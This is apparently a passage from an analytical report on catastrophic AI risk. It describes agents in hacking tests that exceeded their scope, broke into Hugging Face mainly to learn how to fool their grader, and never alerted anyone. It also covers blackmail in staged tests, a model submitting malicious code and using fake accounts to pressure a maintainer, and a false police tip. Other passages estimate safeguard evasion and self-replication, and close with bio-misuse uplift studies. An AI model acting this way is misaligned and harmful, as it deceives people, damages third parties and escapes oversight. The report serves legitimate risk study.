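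*Keep The Future Human* proposes "Tool AI", which would stay under guaranteed human control. Developers could combine several AI systems with ordinary software so that people could monitor how the parts worked together. Some parts might be hard to understand, but none would come close to general intelligence.

Carlsmith describes how such a combination might replace a company's chief executive. One system generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find each plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. The combined system is trying to make money for the company even though no single part is. Splitting an agent into harmless parts therefore does not stop it from being an agent, but it does let people take over one of the jobs. For instance, real judges could review the plans in place of the third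 system.

However, the judges would be slow. If each of the other three steps takes a second and the judges take an hour, the judges account for more than 99.9 percent of the total time. A competitor that replaced them with software that also took a second could make about 900 decisions in the time the first company made one.

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect AI agents anyway. Agents are useful because tasks such as running an experiment or selling a product involve choosing actions for their results. Building agents may also be the most efficient way to get other abilities, just as customers who want wooden tables give carpenters a reason to make flammable ones, even if nobody wants a table that burns. Finally, planning could emerge unintentionally. A system trained hard enough to predict text, much of which people wrote while pursuing goals, might learn to plan, and its designers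 might be unable to tell.

He puts most weight on usefulness, and says it would be a substantial comfort if agents were not uniquely useful. Developments since then have not been very reassuring. When Google announced in May 2026 that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $917, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticized the announcement at length, noting, for example, that Google's "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines. But they agreed that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no human help.

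An agent can be dangerous without having a permanent objective. Carlsmith's definition includes systems that have an objective only while they are working on a task. A system that stops after an hour has less time to accumulate power, but it could still do a great deal of damage in that time. So this objection is best understood as a proposal that developers refrain from building capable agents. If they did, the third premise would be true because no such agents existed.

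### Power, chips and repairs

AI systems depend on people in a way that bacteria do not. They run on chips that people make in a few extremely complicated factories, and on electricity from grids that people operate and repair. If a disaster killed everyone tomorrow, most power stations would probably stop within days or weeks, and the AI systems would stop too. Even with uninterrupted power, the hardware would wear out. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 60 percent would be left after ten years and 8 percent after fifty.

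The same dependence gives people a way to intervene. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face never moved their own weights, the numbers that make up a neural network, off OpenAI's computers. As a last resort, somebody could have unplugged the right machines.

Dependence on human labour is a good reason to doubt that an AI system could soon kill everyone and carry on without us. It is less of an obstacle to permanently disempowering humanity, which also counts as an existential catastrophe. Dictators depend on farmers, soldiers and engineers, but a single farmer can seldom bring a dictator down. A system that needed human labour could pay for it, or deceive people about whom they were working for, and would have a strong reason to keep its workers alive.

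A reckless AI system might also destroy the people it depended on, as some infections kill their hosts and die with them. This could happen if the system had a short-term objective or misunderstood how power stations work. Humanity would still be extinct even if the system stopped running a week later. A competent planner with long-term objectives would avoid this mistake, so dependence on people restrains capable systems more than reckless ones.

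The restraint may not last either. Carlsmith notes that an increasingly automated economy would make it easier for misaligned systems to use infrastructure that does not rely on people. Robots that could mine, build and repair would remove the need for human workers, and companies have commercial reasons to develop them. Until such robots exist, a system with strategic awareness would do better to wait.

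People also have to know there is a problem before they will switch a system off. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that in the OpenAI case, about two months passed before the company had a full picture of what had happened. A system that copied its weights to computers in several countries would be even harder to switch off, because every copy would have to be shut down. So AI needs people to keep running, at least for now, but this does not show that it needs them to start the harm.

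### The developer who made the mistake

Somebody has to train an AI system, give it tools and decide that it is safe enough to run. If it does harm, that person has presumably made a mistake, so the danger from AI would still depend on careless people.

Some security specialists reacted this way to the Hugging Face break-in. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, quotes one who told TechCrunch that what others call an escape just means "you failed to build the sandbox correctly, so of course it escaped". A sandbox is an isolated environment for running untrusted software. This one had a connection for installing software packages that led to the open internet, and Saunders compares the setup to a room with a door in it.

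This is a reasonable account of the root cause, an earlier condition that somebody could have changed to prevent the harm. It leaves out the proximate cause, the event that directly brought the harm about. A weak lock helps to explain a burglary, but there is no burglary without a burglar. Similarly, the weak sandbox helps to explain the harm here, but the proximate cause was the agents' choice to leave it.

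Human agents have root causes too. A murder can be traced back to the murderer's parents, and perhaps to a parole board that misjudged him, but it still needed a murderer. Every AI system has human root causes because people make them, which is why the definition of a self-starting risk does not count building a technology as setting off the harm.

It is more informative to compare the developer's error with a slip by one of Torres's 500 people with doomsday buttons, since one error could be enough in either case. Only a few companies can train the most capable systems. If there are ten, and each has a 1 percent chance per decade of releasing a catastrophic one, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent. The same 1 percent chance for each of the 500 people gives about 99 percent. By this measure, developers differ from the people with buttons only in being fewer and more closely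 watched.

The two errors differ because a button does the same thing whoever presses it, while an AI system at large could look for other people's errors and combine them. Suppose five safeguards stand between a system and a disaster, and each fails one time in ten, independently of the others. A random accident would get past all five once in 100,000 times. A system that could try each safeguard ten times, without anyone noticing the failed attempts, would have a 65 percent chance of getting past each one and about a 12 percent chance of getting past all five.

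A disaster therefore doesn't require many careless people to make mistakes at the same moment. Thousands of people have already reused a password or left a server without updates, usually without consequence because nobody is looking for these mistakes. A misaligned system could find and exploit them, as a determined human hacker does. So once such a system is running, defending against it is more like defending against a malicious person than a careless one, even if carelessness let it out.

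The developer may not have been careless. If designers cannot tell whether a system is planning, a diligent team could run every known test and still release a dangerous system. Others might suspect the danger and go ahead. Carlsmith discusses designers who think their system will quite likely seek power and deploy it anyway. He still counts the result as unintended, though lawyers would call the designers' conduct reckless. The New Indian Express blames competition, since a laboratory that stops advancing looks imprudent to its investors and gives a rival the advantage. An AI catastrophe would always involve people, but their fault could range from none to recklessness.

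### How catalogues divide the blame

Researchers who classify AI risks have to decide whom or what to name as the cause. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* summarizes Roman Yampolskiy's taxonomy, which sorts the ways an AI system could become dangerous by timing, before or after deployment, and by whether the cause is external or internal. External causes include people who make a system dangerous on purpose or by mistake. Internal causes arise within the system, for instance when it modifies itself. A developer's error is hard to classify because the root cause is external but the proximate cause may be internal. Another scheme summarized in the same paper has separate categories for human agency, the AI system's agency, the relationship between the two, many agents, and no agency.

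*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the largest catalogue, is based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and classifies 1,480 of them by cause. The classification records the *entity* responsible (a human, an AI system, or "other") and the *intent*. A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is unexpected.

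The frameworks in the repository's first version, from 2024, attributed 51 percent of its 777 risks to AI systems, 34 percent to humans and 15 percent to neither clearly. They classed 35 percent of the risks as intentional and 37 percent as unintentional, with the rest unclear. By the March 2026 version, the "other" category for entities had grown to 21 percent. It includes harms that arise from the interaction of people and AI, as well as cases where a framework did not specify who or what was responsible. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from such interactions, and say that the frameworks rarely explained how.

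The 51 percent measures how often writers describe AI as the cause of a risk, not how likely or serious the harms are, so it does not support the third premise. A risk described in ten frameworks is counted ten times. "Caused by an AI system" also covers far more than agents. A program that rejects job applicants because of biased training data makes a harmful decision, but it does not plan or seek power. The catalogue shows that writers often blame the machine, but counting their descriptions cannot establish whether a machine could be an agent in Carlsmith's sense.

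### A million copies of one model

If an AI system can be an agent, it seems natural to count it in E, Sotos's term for the number of actors who could end civilization. Sotos himself suggests that E could include machine intelligences with access to the necessary technology. Developers can run a million copies of a model at once, so E could quickly rise by a million.

Suppose that a model has a 1 percent chance of being disposed to do serious harm, and that it is copied a million times. The copies have the same weights, so either all of them have this disposition or none do, and the chance that at least one copy is dangerous remains 1 percent. By contrast, if a million separately raised people each had a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, about 10,000 of them would be. The chance that all of them were harmless would be 0.99 to the power of a million, which is effectively zero.

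The average number of dangerous copies is 10,000 in both cases. In the first, there will almost certainly be about 10,000 dangerous copies and 990,000 harmless ones. In the second, there is a 99 percent chance of no dangerous copies and a 1 percent chance of a million. Treating the copies as independent therefore greatly overstates the chance of trouble and understates how bad it would be. The harmless copies in the first case could help find and stop the dangerous ones, but if all the copies share a fault, using some to monitor the rest may achieve very little.

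Copies of a model do not always act alike, because their instructions and situations differ and their output usually involves some randomness. The New Indian Express reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages before the attack on Hugging Face and about 700 took part. According to Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* (2026), about 95 percent of the agents involved came from a single internal model. Many of the agents that stayed out were therefore probably copies of the same model as those that joined. War on the Rocks notes that some agents refused outright.

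A shared disposition can allow for such differences. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that training has left a model with a flaw that leads to serious harm in one situation out of 10,000. If the flaw existed, testers who tried 1,000 situations would have only about a 10 percent chance of triggering it, while a million copies, each in a different situation, would trigger it about 100 times. Running that many copies makes it almost certain that an existing flaw will be triggered, but the chance that the flaw exists is still 1 percent.

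A better count for Sotos's E would be the number of different models. If developers released 20 a year, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be 18 percent. But the models are less independent than this assumes, since developers train them on much the same text with similar methods. If they all shared the same weakness, the chance would fall towards 1 percent, but if one model was dangerous, they all would be, and no sound model would be left to help with the defence.

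Human groups with murderous aims have trouble recruiting, but a million copies of a dangerous model might not, because they would all start with the same disposition. Still, the agents that refused to attack Hugging Face suggest that the copies would not necessarily agree on what to do.

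## Harmful actions by AI agents that nobody asked for

Until 2026, most of the evidence that AI systems would choose to do harm came from staged tests. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave AI systems from several developers access to email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the system and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs. Models also took harmful actions in scenarios involving corporate espionage and murder. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

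No real people were in danger in these tests, and the researchers had written the scenarios to make blackmail tempting. A model that treated the scenario as fiction might behave differently in a real office. But in the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real companies and tried to deceive real people, though nobody had asked them to.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without the internet. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, because these would have hidden what the models could do. KQED points out that the agents' instructions told them to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

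Many of the agents found a way to leave one another messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. The three had worked from OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack for METR, which evaluates AI models. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet, and shared them with the group. Over the next three days, according to OpenAI, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server programs that process data for Hugging Face's users, and downloaded four private code repositories.

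About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part, but this understates how united the group was, because many of the others were probably not running at the height of the attack. Of the 533 agents that were active at the time and had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined in. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another had found the Hugging Face credentials but vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access, because it considered this manipulation of a real person.

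### What the agents wanted

The agents were trying to score well, but many of them had tasks that nobody could do as instructed. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task without using the intended flaw. However, they believed the grader would read the records of their work and reject any flag obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not using that check, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flags. Their mistake was reasonable, since the published version of the test does include the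 check, according to a commenter on the report's page on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as trying to help the other agents, with some agents given several reasons. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the model that produced them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models that had carried out the attack. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions than Wijk and colleagues do, but neither explanation involves a grudge against Hugging Face.

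The agents knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that the user had authorized only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 records, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted anyone.

Carlsmith argues that an agent with almost any goal will find power useful, and some of this behaviour fits that prediction. Of the 100 agents, 66 were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, but expected more access to be useful for something.

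Self-preservation explains the agents' behavior less well. Some agents recruited others, often ones with little working time left, for experiments that were likely to ruin the volunteers' tasks or end their runs. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated, then concluded that the sacrifice was rational because its chances were already poor. As a group, the agents gathered resources much as Carlsmith would expect, but many gave up their own prospects to help the others. Perhaps ending one run matters little when the same model is running in thousands of other places.

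Training probably encouraged this behavior. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes unintentionally rewarded the model for cheating and for probing its surroundings, and that the probing became more common during at least one training run.

### Warnings that OpenAI missed

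OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Agents in training started leaving one another messages in May, and an internal team noticed some of this by the end of the month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages and misusing internal software. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and investigators found that agents had taken control of the software. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, a day before the next group of agents began to communicate. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not understood how significant the messages were.

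Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models only on 20 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasizes that OpenAI had not known its agents were attacking anyone.

California sued OpenAI in November. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

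If California is right, OpenAI was at least negligent and perhaps reckless, though the agents' choices would still be the proximate cause of the attack. OpenAI has described the attack as evidence that capable agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", which is compatible with California's claim.

### A test that reached real people

Later the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident. It had asked agents to retrieve a flag from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, as it usually did at the time, and the safeguards against hacking were off.

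AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. Shivam (2026), in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*, reports that agents acted against real targets in ten of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to its own model, Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs. Mythos 5 therefore acted against real targets in about 21 percent of its runs, compared with about 1 percent for the other six models combined.

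In the worst incident, Mythos 5 failed to get the flag by ordinary means, then submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody publicly objected, it edited its earlier messages. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. AISI noticed the problem on the last day of testing, when unusual data transfers set off an alert, and contained it within about an hour.

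Anthropic then replayed the episode from a point shortly before the attack. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 attacked in 83 percent of the replays and three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent. Every replay began after Mythos 5 had already taken most of the steps toward the attack, so the 83 percent does not measure how often it would attack in general. The comparison between models is more informative, because all four were in the same situation, with the same open connection and missing safeguards. Human lapses made the attack possible, but they cannot explain why the models behaved so differently.

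Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If it sincerely believed this, it was more like an actor who fires a gun he thinks is a prop than like a criminal. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, doubt that the belief excuses much. In simulated versions of the incident, the model gave invalid reasons for the belief, and it frequently attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. According to AISI (2026), telling the model that the target was real and unrelated to the test did not lower the rate of attacks.

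These experiments were simulations, so a model that suspected this would have been right. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment. The original incident supports this advice, because Mythos 5 used the same excuse when the maintainer was a real person.

### Anthropic's own incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. It found a fourth incident in August, then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Most of those records probably came from systems with no internet access, where such an incident could not have happened, so four in 481 million probably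 understates how often these incidents occur when Claude can reach the internet. The first search covered only about 141,000 records, in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000.

Unlike in the Hugging Face attack, the models in these cases had reason to believe that their targets were not real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left it connected to the real internet. A model that attacked what it took to be a practice target was doing roughly what the testers had asked, so these four incidents are weaker evidence that AI systems choose to do harm.

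In October Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

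METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Whether models can copy and sustain themselves

None of these agents copied its own model to computers outside its developer's control. A model that could do this and keep the copies running would be self-spreading.

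*RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests by AISI researchers, divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining money or computing power, getting a model's weights out of the developer's systems, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping them running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine groups on the hardest versions. The models could rent computers but had trouble with identity checks and with keeping copies running for long. By the end of 2025, two leading models scored above 60 percent on tests of this kind, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI still thought a real attempt unlikely to succeed, and had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously. Models have become considerably more capable since then.

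A model can spread even if most of its attempts to copy itself fail. Suppose that copying takes four steps and that a model has a 60 percent chance of completing each one. It would complete all four about 13 percent of the time. If each copy could try ten times before anybody shut it down, it would produce 1.3 new copies on average. Any average above 1 means growth, as with R in an epidemic. With a 90 percent chance at each step, two tries would be enough. These figures are only illustrative and assume that failed attempts do not raise an alarm.

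In the Hugging Face case, the agents' project outlasted many of them. The agent that started the main exchange of messages was running short of time, so it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task, which then coordinated hundreds of others. OpenAI had erased an earlier set of messages on 6 July, and new agents started again two days later. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of some of OpenAI's internal software.

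So the harm spread without anyone trying to spread it, and continued after an attempt to remove it, even though no agent had copied itself. But it depended on OpenAI continuing to launch new agents. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all use of the main model.

### Harm without malice

The cases are easier to compare side by side.

| Case | Who started the task? | Did any person mean harm? | Was anyone careless? | What did the AI choose? |
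|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail tests, 2025 | Anthropic's researchers, in a fictional company | No | No, they staged it on purpose | To threaten an executive |
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI, to measure hacking skill | No | Yes, it missed warnings and used an insecure test environment | To break into another company, mostly for clues about the grading |
| AISI's test | AISI, to measure hacking skill | No | Arguably, since it allowed open internet access without the usual safeguards | To attack a real software project and deceive its maintainer |
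| Anthropic's four incidents | Anthropic, in tests that a partner had built | No | Yes, somebody left the internet connected by mistake | To enter real systems that its instructions had described as simulated |
| False police tip | Anthropic | No | Probably, since two months passed before it detected and reported the tip | To send false information to the police |

The clearest result, shown in the third column, is that no person in any of these cases wanted a real company or maintainer to suffer, so AI systems can do harm without a malicious person behind them. For the Hugging Face attack and AISI's test, there is also good evidence that the agents understood they were going beyond what people had asked.

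Most of the serious cases came from hacking tests, in which people had asked for attacks of some kind and had removed the usual safeguards. This behaviour should be much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that its customers' versions have could reduce its models' tendency to attack systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. But running a hundred times as many agents on comparably frustrating tasks would cancel out a hundredfold reduction. The police tip suggests that an agent can do something harmful without exceptional hacking skill.

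The column on carelessness supports the view that developers are at fault. Somebody made a mistake, or at least took a questionable risk, in every case where an agent reached a real target. The only case without a lapse is the staged one, in which no real harm was possible. This does not show that harm always requires a lapse. Investigators can nearly always find a mistake after an accident, and when an agent tries to escape a well-built test environment and fails, there is no incident to investigate. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says its models used several configuration errors in its test environments without compromising anything outside. Nobody knows whether such incidents would stop if developers took all reasonable care, because no developer has yet done so with agents this capable.

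None of the cases came close to an existential catastrophe. Nobody died, the stolen data was limited, and people regained control each time. Carlsmith's fourth step alone requires more than a trillion dollars of damage. The agents were trying to score well on a test, and there is no sign that they sought lasting power over people. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, still considered the break-in a major warning shot and wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one we get.

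### Why METR judged the risk to be low

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR assessed this claim in October 2026, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training meant to make the models behave well. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

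The risk that AI agents will take harmful actions nobody asked for may be low because they have no wish to, because safeguards would stop them, or because they lack the ability. METR's judgement is closest to the third explanation, which is the least reassuring because developers are working hard to make their models more capable. A model could become dangerous even if its aims got no worse and its developer remained as careful. METR was not confident that the methods behind the "low" rating would detect a higher risk, so the rating might stay the same even if the danger increased.

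## How AI changes what malicious people can do

METR's judgement was about what AI systems might do on their own. But a system that gets better at biology or hacking also becomes more useful to people who want to do harm, even if it never acts on its own. Some writers think these people are the more immediate danger.

### The rogue human

In May 2023 a group of AI researchers and company leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan disagreed in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They wrote that any harm a rogue AI might do would be "far more likely at a much earlier stage" to come from a "rogue human" with an AI's help.

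Lazar and colleagues counted negligent and reckless users as rogue humans, as well as terrorists. They worried most about people who already control powerful technology and could use it to gain more power and wealth. Some of those people had signed the statement, and Lazar and colleagues suspected that the regulations these signatories wanted would protect their own companies. They also thought most signatories expected runaway AI only after an unpredictable scientific advance, so they considered the harms already under way more urgent.

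The article doesn't explain in detail why the human should come first, but one reason is fairly clear. A rogue AI needs the ability to do harm, aims that lead it to do so, and a way to evade the people who would stop it. A malicious user already has the aims and can help the AI evade those people, so the AI only has to supply the ability.

A malicious person can use an AI system to cause harm as long as it does what they say. Developers can train the system to refuse dangerous requests, or they can restrict who may use it. And a system that could take power from everybody could presumably take it from the malicious user. A person with an AI could therefore do much of what a rogue AI could do, but might not stay in control of the AI in the largest catastrophes.

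### A person who does the planning

In Carlsmith's account of dangerous AI, one system combines advanced capabilities, planning and strategic awareness. But if a person supplies the planning and strategic awareness, the system needs only the advanced capabilities.

Suppose the system in the paperclip story is brilliant at production but has no concept of power. Its owner, who does understand power, writes the plans, steps in whenever the system faces a strategic decision, hides the project from the authorities and runs the system on more and more computers. In the end the owner controls everything, and everyone else has permanently lost the ability to shape the future. That would be an existential catastrophe, even though one person benefits.

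Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, shows a similar division of labour on a small scale. The worm was highly sophisticated, but people chose the target, gathered the intelligence and planned the operation over several years.

The owner and the system *together* have all three of Carlsmith's properties, so the story only changes where the agency is, but that makes a practical difference. Governments have laws, police and access controls for stopping people, whereas preventing a machine from acquiring bad aims is an unsolved technical problem. A human plotter has to send instructions, buy computing power and move money, which investigators can look for, while an AI system's plans might exist only inside a neural network. A person can also direct only a limited number of systems at once.

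Each of these differences either makes the human plotter easier to stop than an autonomous AI system or limits how much the plotter can do. They are reasons to treat the two dangers differently, but none shows that the human is the greater danger. The case for worrying about the human first therefore depends almost entirely on timing.

Advanced AI is unusual among dual-use technologies because a single system could help with research, hacking and persuasion, and copying it costs almost nothing. Solving alignment would not necessarily solve misuse, because a system that does what its user wants will do so for a malicious user too, unless its developer has taught it when to refuse.

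### Whether people still come first

The timing argument depends on highly skilled systems arriving well before systems that can plan. In hacking, they arrived close together, though malicious people did act first. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organizations. Ten months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

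There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. There is also no known case of a person carrying out a mass-casualty biological attack with AI's help.

AI agents also make the two dangers less distinct, because the human might contribute only a motive and access to the agents. Someone who uses an agent can state a goal and leave the planning to it, so investigators have fewer instructions to find. OpenAI's tests showed that one person can also start a thousand agents without directing each of them.

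Lazar and colleagues are probably still right that malicious use will become a danger before runaway AI does, because a malicious user can exploit an obedient system. But when they wrote, runaway AI seemed distant, and it seemed possible that it would need a breakthrough. If the gap between the two dangers is now a year or two, people will not have time to deal with the first before the second arrives.

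### How many people could start an epidemic

AI could make malicious people more dangerous by giving more of them the skill to carry out attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who fears that if many malicious but otherwise average people get an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". At present, skill and motive rarely coincide. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

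Righetti (2025) tried to quantify this risk in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for GovAI, an AI policy research organization. The model covers individuals and groups of up to five people who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic, defined as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti estimated the model's six parameters for the present and for a future in which AI helps people with both laboratory work and planning an attack.

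| Parameter | Baseline | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 PhDs in laboratory biology; 20 million science and engineering graduates; 200 million others | Same |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% |
| Share whom police or practical obstacles would stop | Differs by group | Same |
| Chance that a capable person tries in a given year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 in a million | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 in a million |
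| Chance that an attack grows into an epidemic | 20% | Same |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | Same |

On these estimates, AI would raise the number of people who could carry out such an attack from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent. The chance over a decade would rise from 1.5 to 10 percent. Expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures are midpoints from simulations, so multiplying the rows of the table does not reproduce them exactly.

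The number of capable people rises 11-fold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are not biologists and Righetti thinks they are less likely than biologists to attempt an attack. This is so even though the estimates assume that easier attacks would tempt more of them. The baseline figures imply that roughly one capable person in 12 million tries each year. That is close to Cooper's estimate of one in ten million for acts that would end civilization, which is another sign that Cooper's estimate was too high.

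These estimates are very uncertain. The 90 percent range is 0.02 to 1.4 percent a year for the baseline and 0.15 to 13 percent with AI help. The ranges overlap so much that today's risk could be higher than the central estimate for the future. Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave similar but slightly lower figures, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. Their agreement supports the model only modestly, because they had all read the same analysis.

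The estimates assume that nobody takes new precautions, and they leave out states and larger groups, so Righetti regards them as closer to a lower bound for biological risk from AI as a whole. Even the upper estimate of 10 million deaths in one epidemic is far short of extinction, and it would take 120 epidemics of that size to reach Bostrom's threshold for devastating civilization.

### What happened when novices tried

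The model's future scenario requires AI to enable an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested how much AI helped beginners with this general kind of work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks the participants worked alone in a real laboratory, with goals but no instructions, on tasks that together model making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

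Five of the 76 people without AI (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did four of the 77 with it (5.2 percent). AI did seem to help with parts of the work. 69 percent of the AI group succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, and the AI group got further on nearly every intermediate step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

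With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. Even the increase in Righetti's scenario falls just within the 95 percent range. At the top of that range, AI would have multiplied the success rate by 2.6, from 6.6 to 17 percent, an increase of slightly more than ten percentage points.

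Even so, the result surprised people who study the subject. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict it. Their median prediction was that 27 percent of the AI group would succeed. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with a median of 40 percent. After seeing the results, the respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a large outbreak in 2028, deliberately or accidentally, from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They said they would raise it to 0.7 percent if a later trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed.

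It matters why the AI helped so little. Laboratory work requires skills that are hard to learn from text, such as handling cells without contaminating them, and both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model. But the models also frequently gave incorrect advice, according to an analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and RAND, two research organizations, summarized in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Better models would fix the bad advice fairly quickly, but they would not give beginners the manual skills they lack. So the more that bad advice caused the failures, the less reassuring a trial of 2025 models is now.

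### Newer models and skilled users

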